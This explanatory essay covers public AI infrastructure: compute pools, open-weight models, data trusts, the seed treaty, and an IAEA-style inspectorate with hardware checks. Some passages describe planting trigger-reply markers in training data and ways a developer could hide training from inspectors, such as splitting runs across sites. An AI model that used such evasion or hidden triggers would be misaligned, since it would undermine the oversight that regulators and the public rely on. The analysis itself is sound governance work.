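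The European Commission announced a second programme in February 2025, with €20 billion for up to five gigafactories of about 100,000 advanced chips each. Private investors would pay most of the cost. A call for informal proposals drew 76 responses, and in January 2026 the EU's member states changed the law so that its supercomputing body could support the selected projects. The AI factories are already operating, but the gigafactories are still a plan that depends on investors. Even if each new chip were as powerful as two H100s, five gigafactories would have about a fifth of the compute that Google held at the end of 2025.

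In their brief, Tarkowski and Sieker support public compute but warn that chips alone will not make Europe less dependent. If start-ups use public compute to build services on top of American models, European taxpayers will have subsidised American companies' sales. They make a similar complaint about Apply AI, a European plan to spend more than €1 billion on spreading AI through industry and public services. They want the EU to use public compute for a family of open-source models, and public agencies to buy those models to help create demand.

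### How a regional pool might share its chips

Most countries cannot afford a supercomputer like Alps or JUPITER. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, participants called for worldwide oversight of AI and proposed shared regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of compute. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would create the pools together, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

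Research and adapting existing models need not take much computing power. A speaker quoted by Digital Watch put Africa's needs at 2.5 million chip-hours a year, which fewer than 300 chips running all the time would supply. That would cost $15 million to $25 million at the commercial rates Sanders and Schneier assume. The estimate would make sense for these uses, but not for training large models or answering the questions of more than a billion people. Apertus needed more than twice as many chip-hours for its main training run.

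Suppose Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda and Burundi share 300 chips. If repairs take up 5% of the time, the chips provide about 2.5 million chip-hours a year, but the countries' laboratories request 3.5 million. Kenya makes 50% of the payments, Rwanda 28%, Uganda 20% and Burundi 2%. The requests and payments are invented. The table compares four ways to divide the time, in thousands of chip-hours.

| | Request | Equal shares | By population | By payment | Equal shares, with spare hours passed on |
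|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,800 | 625 | 1,040 | 1,250 | 850 |
| Uganda | 700 | 625 | 930 | 500 | 700 |
| Rwanda | 900 | 625 | 275 | 700 | 850 |
| Burundi | 100 | 625 | 255 | 50 | 100 |

Equal shares give Burundi 525,000 hours it has no use for, while Kenya gets about a third of what it wants. Dividing the hours by population wastes fewer of them but leaves Rwanda short, although its laboratories have more work for the chips than Uganda's do. Dividing them by payment gives the poorest member half of its very small request.

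The last column starts from equal shares. Burundi takes only 100,000 hours, which leaves 800,000 for each of the others. Uganda needs only 700,000, so Kenya and Rwanda split the rest and get 850,000 each. Every hour is allocated, and any country that asks for no more than an equal share receives everything it asked for. Countries could still exaggerate their needs. If Uganda asked for 900,000 hours, it would receive 800,000, so the pool would need to penalise members that booked time and left it idle.

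An annual quota also does not settle who goes first. If Rwanda used its 850,000 hours for one training run on every chip in the pool, the run would take about four months, and the other three countries would have to wait. Otherwise, Rwanda would have to spread the run over the whole year on about a hundred chips.

The rule chosen will probably depend on who chooses it. With one vote each, the three smaller contributors could outvote Kenya, which might then leave and buy its own chips. If votes were proportional to payments, Kenya could block any rule it disliked. A foundation or chip company that donated most of the equipment might insist on choosing the projects. A panel of scientists could judge applications on merit, but countries that already had strong universities would tend to win. The country hosting the chips could also disconnect the others, even if that broke the rules.

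European countries have combined several of these methods. The EU's supercomputing body and a group of countries jointly own LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The EU body awards half of the computing time to applicants from across Europe, mainly on merit, and the group's members divide the other half in proportion to what they paid. East African countries could reach a similar compromise by reserving a minimum for each country and letting reviewers award the rest.

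The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, discussed a different model in *Bridging the compute divide* (2025). A Global Alliance for Computational Power would imitate Gavi, the vaccine fund. Gavi's board includes donor governments, recipient governments, vaccine makers and international agencies, so neither donors nor recipients decide alone. A compute alliance would find it harder than Gavi does to estimate need. The number of births in a country is a good guide to how many childhood vaccines it needs, but a laboratory's need for chips depends on its ambitions, and nearly every laboratory could use more.

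### What open-weight models change

In June the American government ended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide with one order to Anthropic. No government could end access to Apertus that way, because thousands of people outside Switzerland already have the weights. Ticino could keep using Apertus for translation even if the Swiss team shut down.

Users still need machines to run these models, however. The weights of the larger Apertus model take up about 132 gigabytes, so it needs at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Someone who rents those chips no longer depends on the model's owner but still depends on the cloud company. The smaller Apertus model can run on a single good graphics card, which a clinic or newsroom could buy.

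The same freedom makes an open-weight model impossible to recall. People who download Apertus from its official page must accept an acceptable-use policy, and the team can then notify them of updates. But it cannot make anyone install an update, and the licence allows users to pass copies on. Mottley's off switch would not work either, because Barbados could order a company to stop serving the model but could not find every copy on a private computer. This would matter a great deal for a model that found software flaws as well as Mythos does, but it matters little for one that makes frequent mistakes and cannot do much unsupervised.

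The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and they come from Chinese companies. Apertus is much further behind. Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at a Swiss company that uses it, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Some of the gap comes from the team's decisions to use only openly available data and to remove more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training.

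A government that wants a capable model that nobody can switch off might therefore choose a Chinese one over Apertus. It would save the cost of training, but it would not know what data the developer had used and would depend on the developer to release the next version. Singapore's public AI programme trained the first versions of its SEA-LION model from scratch, on a small scale, then switched to adapting open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. It has since adapted Apertus, because it wanted to know exactly what had gone into the model's training.

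### Pay, politics and dependence

The Vanderbilt group expected public AI to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood replies that such people do not exist in AI, because companies will pay far more for the same skills. Lockwood thinks money alone would not stop experts from leaving for industry, and that governments would also need to offer a clear mission and a workplace that suits ambitious people.

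Apertus suggests that hiring is less of an obstacle for modest projects than this argument implies. Universities found about a hundred people to build it without having to outbid OpenAI for the most sought-after engineers, though it is not a frontier model. Lockwood also praises American national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, where contractors manage publicly funded supercomputers and do not have to follow civil service pay scales. The hiring problem is therefore a stronger argument against building AI inside a ministry than against public funding.

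Other critics do not want the state to train a model at all. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, responds to the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a public AI model. He predicts that politicians would choose data-centre sites to please voters and that the model would be obsolete before it was finished. He also fears that each new administration would change which newspapers the model relied on. He cites Healthcare.gov, the American insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013, as a warning. The example is less damaging than it sounds, because private contractors did most of the work and the repaired site was enrolling millions of people within months.

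The worry about political bias is more serious. Users could abandon a biased public model for a private one, but schoolchildren and benefit claimants might have to use whatever model their government chose. Publishing the data, training methods and charter, as the Swiss do, would at least let outsiders detect a change. Keeping politicians away from the developers would offer more protection, but it would weaken the democratic control that advocates of public AI want. Many countries handle the same conflict in public broadcasting by letting the legislature set the budget and general purpose while an independent board makes the daily decisions.

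Public projects also buy from the companies whose power they are meant to reduce. Alps and JUPITER both run on Nvidia chips, and AWS helped launch the Public AI Inference Utility. Tarkowski and Sieker cite an estimate that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud services and software, 83% of it with American companies. Tarkowski and Sieker want vital services to keep running if a supplier fails, but regard complete independence as neither achievable nor desirable. Owning machines helps, because a foreign government can end a cloud contract overnight, while chips in Lugano will keep working until they break or become too slow to be worth running. Switzerland will then have to buy replacements, and may have only a few suppliers to choose from.

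Supporters of public models disagree about how good the models have to be. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says the project is not about competing with private companies' frontier models. Tarkowski and Sieker likewise think it neither realistic nor desirable for Europe to copy the United States or China. But *Public AI*, the Bertelsmann white paper they wrote with two colleagues, also calls for at least one fully open model that is nearly as capable as the best commercial systems.

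These aims conflict because commercial systems keep improving, and a public model can stay close to them only if its budget grows too. A small rich country can afford a model that is two years behind, which can translate documents, search archives and serve languages that companies ignore. But such a model gives a bank little help against attackers who have a frontier model, and OpenAI will not lower its prices to match a rival that cannot do the same work.

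## Shared and public control of training data

A public model that is two years behind puts little pressure on OpenAI. But OpenAI and its rivals all need training data, much of which is text, pictures and recordings that other people made. Some reformers would therefore leave the chips and models with the companies and give the public control over the data.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national body that would gather training data and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The body would also use its bargaining power to set conditions on the models.

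### Why data needs its own rules

Training data is harder for a public body to take back than chips it has lent out. It can order a company to delete a dataset, but it cannot easily tell whether the company kept a copy. Deletion also does not change a model already trained on the data, because the weights retain what the model learned. Engineers can try to remove the influence of particular material from a model, but the only dependable method is to retrain it without that material.

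Data also comes from far more people than chips do. Chan and colleagues point out that one person who withholds her writing has almost no bargaining power, because a few pieces of text make little difference to a large model. Millions of people acting together might have some power, but they would need an organisation to negotiate for them.

### One dataset under four arrangements

Suppose 1,000 Kenyan nurses each write 200 questions about medicines, with answers that a pharmacist has checked. OpenAI would like to train on the 200,000 entries, none of which is on the web.

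In a data commons, everyone may use the data under shared rules. Suppose nurses upload entries about their patients under a public licence. Volunteers remove the patients' names and correct mistakes, and the project publishes the collection. OpenAI can then download it without asking anyone. A nurse can refuse to contribute, and the project can drop her entries from the next edition, but nobody can stop OpenAI from using the published collection as long as it follows the licence.

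In a data trust, the nurses hand their rights over the data to trustees, who have a legal duty to act in the nurses' interest. OpenAI has to apply to the trustees, who might refuse or agree on condition that Kenyan clinics can use the finished model for free. A single nurse usually cannot overrule the trustees, though she may be able to leave before they grant the next licence. Garrido-Merchán recounts that Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, who developed the idea, wanted many trusts with different terms so that people could choose among them. A data cooperative is similar, but its members vote on the rules themselves.

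Data trusts are difficult to set up. *Essential requirements for establishing and operating data trusts* (2020) draws on the experience of 15 Canadian organisations to list twelve minimum requirements. They include legal authority to hold the data, an accountable governing body, training for everyone who uses the data, and continuing consultation with the public. *Terms of Care* (2026) also identifies legal obstacles. In Europe, for example, people cannot pass all their data protection rights to a trustee.

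A licensing pool exists mainly to earn money. The nurses authorise one body to sell access and divide the income. If OpenAI pays $1 million and the pool keeps 10% for its costs, the nurses receive $4.50 per entry, or $900 each. A nurse can stay out of the pool, but once she joins, the pool will normally sell access to her entries to any developer that pays. Songwriters have long used such pools to collect royalties from broadcasters. In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, began offering AI companies a collective licence to train on its members' music. Its first customer was a start-up called Songfox.

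A data space leaves data with whoever already holds it, and adds common rules and software that let others find it and apply to use it. It may cover a country or a region. The nurses' hospitals would keep the entries on their own computers and list them in a catalogue. OpenAI would apply for a permit from a public authority, which could refuse, and would then train its model inside a secure system that the authority supervises. Depending on the law, the hospitals may have to cooperate, and the nurses may have only a right to opt out.

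Under any of the last three arrangements, the nurses' side needs to settle terms for the model as well as the data. If a one-year licence covers only the data, OpenAI can delete the entries when the year ends and keep selling a model trained on them.

### Open collections

Several teams have shown that developers can train a competent model without using anyone's work against their wishes. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, books and transcripts. The team used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both did about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of compute. Meta released those models in 2023, and they were small even then,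 so the result does not show that open text is enough for a frontier model.

Much less text is available under open licences in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection of German text to date, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is about a thirteenth of the number of tokens used to train the second Common Pile model. Every part of the collection has a licence at least as permissive as CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets companies use a work commercially if they credit its creator and share any adapted version on the same terms. Lawyers disagree about whether a trained model counts as an adapted version.

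Libraries and archives supply a lot of older material. *Common Corpus* (2025) includes about 2 million books from the Internet Archive and 50,000 Dutch books and periodicals from the archive Delpher. Their copyright has expired, so anyone may use them for any purpose. Many date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and scanning software misread some of the pages. These works can teach a model a lot about language and history, but a model that learned medicine from them would endanger the nurse's patients. Pleias, a French developer, has trained its own models on an expanded version of the collection, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025).

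The same guide describes Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers record speech in more than 120 languages and give up all rights to the recordings. A volunteer who records Swahili so that phones can understand her cannot object if a government uses the recordings to build a system for monitoring calls.

Open collections increase the number of people who can build a model, but they give contributors no veto over how the data is used. *Public AI* argues that datasets should be public goods and should also be protected from companies that profit from them without giving anything back. A licence can provide that protection only by excluding or charging some users, which makes the data less open.

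Mistakes in open data, like those in open-weight models, are hard to correct once people have copies. In 2023 researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open collection of more than 5 billion image links and captions. Its publisher, LAION, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024.

### Data that its holders can refuse to share

Many Indigenous groups have never accepted that data should be open by default. Under the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), a people should collectively govern the data about them. Garrido-Merchán notes that a dataset can be completely open and still violate this authority.

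Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, put a similar idea into practice in 2018, when about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software. Its licence reserves the data for projects that benefit Māori, and it has turned away a company that wanted to buy the recordings. *Terms of Care* examines how disability communities could turn shared priorities into enforceable licence terms. It cautions that such methods were designed for local settings, while AI systems operate around the world.

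The European Union is building data spaces in more than a dozen fields. The European Health Data Space, which covers about 450 million people, has the most developed legal framework. From March 2029, hospitals and other holders will have to make many kinds of health record available for approved purposes, which include training AI. A developer will apply to a national authority, work in a secure system and take out only material that does not identify anyone. Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason, although member states may override this for some public purposes. No developer has yet trained a model under these rules. The authorities will have to decide when a model is safe to take out, since its weights could contain details from individual records.

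### The seed treaty

Governments have already tried to run an international commons that collects payments from commercial users. Plant breeders need old and wild varieties for traits such as disease resistance, and these varieties often come from other countries. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (ITPGRFA), adopted in 2001, put 64 kinds of food and forage crops into a shared system. By June 2023 the system offered more than 1.3 million samples.

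Anyone who takes a sample accepts a standard contract. Switzer, Morgera and colleagues (2023) explain in *Compilation of lessons learned from other international funding mechanisms* that a company must pay only if it sells a variety that contains treaty material and stops others from using that variety for research and breeding, usually with a patent. It then owes 0.77% of its sales of that variety. Or it can choose to pay 0.5% of its sales of the entire crop, whether or not the seeds contain treaty material. If rivals remain free to breed from a variety, the contract only encourages payment. The money goes into a common fund, mainly for farmers in developing countries, so nobody has to work out which country's seed earned it.

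Suppose a company sells $100 million of wheat seed a year, including $20 million of patented varieties with treaty material. It would owe $154,000 under the first option (0.77% of sales of those varieties) and $500,000 under the second (0.5% of all its wheat seed sales). The first option is cheaper until the patented varieties make up about 65% of wheat sales, so a company that wants to save money will pay by variety for many years. *Dynamic analysis of possible changes in the provisions* (Stannard, Caracciolo and Hillery, 2014) models a stricter system in which nobody avoids treaty seed and more varieties have to pay. Even then, the two options would not cost companies the same until 2038, when the fund would receive at most $42.68 million a year. The paper presents this as a theoretical ceiling, not a forecast.

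The treaty's members hoped to raise $116 million from all sources between July 2009 and December 2014, according to ITPGRFA's *Strategic Plan for the Implementation of the Benefit-sharing Fund* (2017). By May 2025 the fund had received only $36.9 million in total. ITPGRFA's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) shows that governments gave 90% of this, while companies paid $824,680 under the contract, or 2.2%. Nunhems, a Dutch company, paid almost nine-tenths of the companies' total.

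Switzer and colleagues give several reasons. Breeding a new variety takes years, so sales come long after a company receives the seed. Companies can often get similar seed from private collections or from countries outside the treaty. The system excludes major crops such as soybeans. Where payment is voluntary, companies that pay are at a disadvantage to rivals that do not.

Breeders can also work from a plant's genetic sequence, which they may be able to download without handling the seed. Developing countries wanted payment for this use to be compulsory, but some rich countries insisted that it be voluntary. In November 2025, after 12 years of negotiations, the treaty's members failed to agree on reforms at a meeting in Lima. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) attributes the failure partly to a lack of trust, since countries that had shared their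 seeds had received almost no money from users. The members, who decide by consensus, also failed to agree on a new target for the fund, although the chair had suggested only $6 million to $8 million.

The treaty has done better at sharing seeds than at sharing income. Switzer and colleagues cite an estimate by the Crop Trust, a related fund for seed banks, that one potato variety bred from seed-bank material has been worth $1 billion to Ugandan farmers. A data commons could likewise benefit the public without earning anything from AI companies.

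AI developers would have less excuse than breeders for paying slowly, because they can sell a model within months of training it. But they could avoid a contract even more easily, since they can often find another copy of the same text. A levy on all their sales would remove the need to trace the data. Norway's government already pays the seed fund 0.1% of the value of national seed sales. The Cali Fund for genetic sequence data, which governments agreed to create in 2024, asks large companies in the relevant industries for a share of their profits or revenue, but contributions are voluntary, as Keating reported in *COP16*.

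At the seed treaty's rate of 0.5%, an AI developer with $10 billion in annual sales would owe $50 million a year, more than the seed fund has received in total. However, a levy would raise money for the public without giving people any say over the models.

### Whether control of data gives control of models

Chan and colleagues propose a trust that would control access to data from the internet and from paid annotators. They argue that developers cannot train the most capable models without this data, so the trust could demand audits, limits on use and royalties. The royalties could support artists and others whose work the models draw on, much as a Canadian levy on blank cassettes and CDs supported musicians.

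Developers have already copied much of the open web, however, and a new trust could not undo that. Te Hiku's licence did not keep Māori speech out of commercial models. OpenAI reported that it had trained its Whisper speech model, released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of internet audio that it classed as Māori. Chan and colleagues reply that the web keeps growing and that developers need fresh material. The nurses' entries are an example, because a model trained before a medicine went on sale cannot have learned its side effects. But a trust that controls only new data can bargain only over the improvement that this data brings.

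Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, further weakens the trust's bargaining power. Chan and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2023 and cited it as a reason to act early. Synthetic data works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the correct ones. It is a poor substitute for observation, since even a million plausible patient histories written by a model may not show that two medicines have been harming people in Nairobi.

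National copyright law also limits what a trust can refuse. Japan and Singapore allow developers to train on many copyrighted works without permission. The European Union allows this unless the owner has opted out. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not build a library from pirated copies. A developer could respond to a strict national trust by training in another country, unless it had to comply with the trust to sell in a market it needed.

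Even a strong legal right is of limited use if nobody can tell what data a developer trained on. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret markers in the trust's data, each pairing an unusual cue with an unrelated reply. A model trained on the data would answer the cue with that reply. They admit that nobody may be able to make markers that are reliable, hard to find and harmless to the model. The markers also could not show whether the developer had used other data.

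For the trust to check what data a model was trained on, the developer would have to hand over copies of the weights saved during training and a record of the data used between them. The trust would repeat some of the training steps and check that it got nearly the same weights. Repeating every step would take as much computing as training the model, and no method of choosing which steps to repeat is certain to catch a developer that cheats. The trust would also need access to the final weights to confirm that the public was using the model it had checked.

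Outsiders have some evidence of what a model was trained on. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A model may also reveal training data by reproducing it, though most of the data leaves no such obvious trace. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German songwriters' society, because ChatGPT could reproduce lyrics by GEMA's members.

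A trust that held all the data Chan and colleagues want it to hold would have its own dangers. They suggest that a government could require companies such as Google and Meta to transfer their users' data to the trust, which they consider better than leaving the data under unaccountable private control. People who fear state surveillance would disagree, since the data could include their email. Chan and colleagues recognise that a government might press the trust to help its intelligence services or to remove embarrassing facts from the training data. They would make the trust independent, like a central bank, and fund it partly from royalties. Companies might also try to capture the trust by lobbying the government or corrupting board members.

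Control works best for data that is not on the open web and that developers cannot generate or buy elsewhere, such as hospital records, recordings of little-used languages and experts' corrections. The holders can refuse access before anyone copies the data, and they can bargain again whenever a developer needs an update. They can also let developers train models on the data without handing it over. In federated learning, which Garrido-Merchán describes, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights. A hospital can withdraw before the next round of training, but its earlier changes remain in the shared model.

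This lets the holders veto one use of their data, and perhaps one ability of a model, but does not let them direct everything the developer builds. If the nurses kept OpenAI from training on their 200,000 entries, ChatGPT would still answer questions about medicines, though perhaps less well. AI companies also hold a great deal of private data, such as the email and searches of Google's users and the posts of Meta's, so a rule that let every holder refuse access would also protect these companies from their competitors.

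## An international inspectorate for AI developers

An international inspectorate could find out what an AI developer is building, whereas people who withhold their data can only deny the developer one input. Companies and states would keep their chips, data and models, and outside inspectors would check how they used them. Most versions of the idea copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

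### How inspection would work

States tell the IAEA what nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors compare these records with the material, fit seals and cameras, and return on a schedule or at short notice. For AI, the process would have five steps:

1. States register large data centres, with their owners and the number of chips.
2. Developers declare each training run above a set size before they start it.
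3. Inspectors check the declarations against records, power use and the chips themselves.
4. The agency reports serious breaches to a political body of member states.
5. Members stop selling advanced chips to a state that remains in breach.

Much of the third step would be bookkeeping. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which could supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its owner declares 140 million for training a new model, 30 million for answering users and 6 million lost to repairs. Inspectors would ask about the other 40 million. The chips may have stood idle, but 40 million chip-hours is more than six times what the Swiss model Apertus needed for its main training run.

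Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests keeping routine checks light, with automatic logs and scheduled reviews. Inspectors would look more closely if a developer missed a report, if its computing did not match its declarations, or if someone credible accused it of cheating. After a first breach, the developer would have to fix the problem and accept extra monitoring, and it would lose its certificate if the breach continued. Only serious or repeated breaches would go to the political body.

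An international AI inspectorate could not cut off a developer's supply of chips. Like the IAEA, whose board can report a state to the UN Security Council, it would depend on governments to impose sanctions and export controls. The inspectorate would oversee developers, but the power to stop them would lie with the states that make chips. Inspections might make a nurse in Nairobi safer from a model that helps someone build a weapon, but they would give her no say in what ChatGPT tells her about medicines.

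Inspection costs little compared with building frontier models. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and its members pay for it roughly according to their wealth. An AI agency could work without a developer's chips, but it would have to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they inspected.

### Belfield's three linked institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out the most detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The plan starts with national law. A developer would first have to notify its government before a very large training run. Later it might have to submit a written case that the run was safe, as the operator of a nuclear plant does, and wait for approval. It would also have to protect its model weights from theft, let auditors see how its data centres were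 used, and share its safety tests. Eventually the government could block a release. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier model.

An International AI Agency would then align these national rules and check that states applied them. The body proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues would certify countries, whereas Belfield's would examine companies and data centres directly. It would also help members get access to AI, just as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy as well as inspecting it. This help would give poorer countries a reason to join.

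Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the government institutes that already test AI models. These institutes would share methods, agree on standards at international summits, and begin with remote checks, leaving visits to data centres until last. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the IAEA opened.

The third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would penalize states that did not comply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. They would begin with a registry that gave each chip an identity number. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, the Taiwanese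 chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow, then security features in the chips, and finally the ban on sales to states outside the system.

The threat could work because AI chips age quickly. A state that had stockpiled them would fall behind within a few years unless it could buy more. Members could also restore a state's access once it complied.

Critics have long complained that the NPT divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. Belfield accepts that a chip agreement would invite the same complaint, especially from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could stop allies from undercutting one another's rules, but it would give them no information about China's laboratories.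 He replies that American export controls already keep advanced chips from China, and that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access.

Events have weakened two of Belfield's assumptions. He cited assessments that chip smuggling was small, but Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. He also expected the export controls to last and grow stricter. In August 2025, however, the American government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, as Gomes recounts. A state that had lost its chips for breaking safety rules might hope for a similar deal.

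### Which training runs a threshold covers

Inspectors cannot examine every program that runs on an AI chip, so most proposals cover only training runs above a certain amount of computing. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is:

number of chips × operations per second for each chip × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If H100s achieve 40% of that rate in practice, 100,000 of them would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days.

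The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 American executive order required reporting above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Belfield, GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, which would put GPT-4 above the European threshold but below the American one. At the speed assumed above, the main training run for Apertus took somewhat less than 10²⁵ operations, so it would be below both thresholds.

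A threshold is useful because a government can apply it before a model exists. Regulating dangerous abilities directly would be better, but developers often discover these only after training. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

However, developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. The table applies that rate to a model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and shows how long it would take to train on Alps, the supercomputer used to train Apertus.

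| Year | Operations needed | Time on Alps | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 18 months | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 weeks | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 days | No | No |

Within four years, many universities would be able to build a model that once required one of the world's largest data centres, and neither threshold would cover it. Meanwhile, the largest developers use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold also covers more of their routine work. If the agency raises the threshold, it stops inspecting models with abilities that worried it two years earlier, but if it lowers the threshold, it has to inspect a great deal of ordinary research.

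Belfield would raise the threshold over time so that it always covered only a few frontier systems. This would not stop older abilities from spreading, but a delay can still be useful. If criminals get a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview two years after software companies do, the companies will have had two years to repair their programs.

Counting training operations also misses some sources of ability. A developer can improve a finished model with a little more training, teach a small model to imitate a large one, or let a model compute for longer before it answers. An agency would therefore have to test what models can do as well as count the operations used to train them.

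### What the hardware can check

Many treaty proposals assume that chips could report how they are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) examines whether engineers can build such chips. The survey sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose (monitoring, verification or enforcement) and by readiness. Some appear at more than one readiness level because they have both an easier and a harder version.

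| Readiness | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | A working prototype or a system already in use | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, visits by inspectors, export controls |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | Meters on chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off switches built into chips |
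| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Chips that start a large training run only when several parties have approved it |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be less than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

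With an off switch, a chip would need a new digital licence at regular intervals, and would slow down or stop without one. Whoever issued the licences could disable another country's data centres from abroad, a power that the IAEA does not have over reactors. Gomes would require several governments to agree before anyone used the switch, and would let independent auditors see a record of every decision.

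Ansari's main finding is that the devices a treaty between rivals would need most are the least ready. A national regulator can start with billing records and identity checks because it has legal power over the companies that supply them. Rival states would want evidence that does not depend on trusting each other's companies. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the missing devices, and another four years to deploy them widely. Meanwhile, chipmaking may spread to more countries, and governments would lose their chance to make a handful of manufacturers install the devices. Ansari estimates that this would happen between 2032 and 2036, so work that began now might finish barely in time or too late.

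These ratings are one engineer's reading of published research, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. They also assume an opponent who can take a chip apart. Ansari thinks a device does not have to withstand every attack by a state with a specialised laboratory, as long as the attack leaves traces an inspector could find. Some of the IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

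An inspectorate that opened next year would have to rely on people, documents and electricity meters. In cooperative tests, software monitoring power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against a developer trying to hide. In April, Ansari could find no published study of how often power monitoring alone mistakes other work for AI training. By September, early results suggested that patterns of electricity use could help tell the two apart, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. A developer might also be able to split its training between several sites, making each less conspicuous.

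### Uranium, chips and weights

Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium. Both turn a scarce input into something more dangerous, in large, expensive plants that use a lot of power. The AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each item on the list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls.

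The comparison is much weaker for what comes out of the data centre.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No | Only with an advanced factory | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, by learning it |
| Can outsiders detect it? | Often, by its radiation | In large numbers, by heat and power use | Rarely, though the files are very large | No |
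| How long is it useful? | Indefinitely | A few years at the frontier | Indefinitely, though newer models overtake it | Until someone finds a better one |

An inspector cannot recover stolen model weights the way they can recover stolen uranium, so inspection has to happen mainly before and during training, while the developer still needs a large data centre.

Nuclear inspectors can also use instruments to tell peaceful uranium from the dangerous kind. Most reactor fuel is less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. No comparable measurement separates peaceful from dangerous uses of AI, since the same model can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank or for a thief.

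Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread would be so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield answers this kind of objection by arguing that although trained models may be intangible, they are trained on physical machines. That argument holds for frontier models as long as they need enormous data centres. It doesn't help with older abilities that a university can reproduce, or with weights that a developer has already published.

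### Iran, Syria and Russia

Inspectors can find a breach without being able to end it. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), an article on the legal website Lawfare, examines three cases involving the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out similar inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

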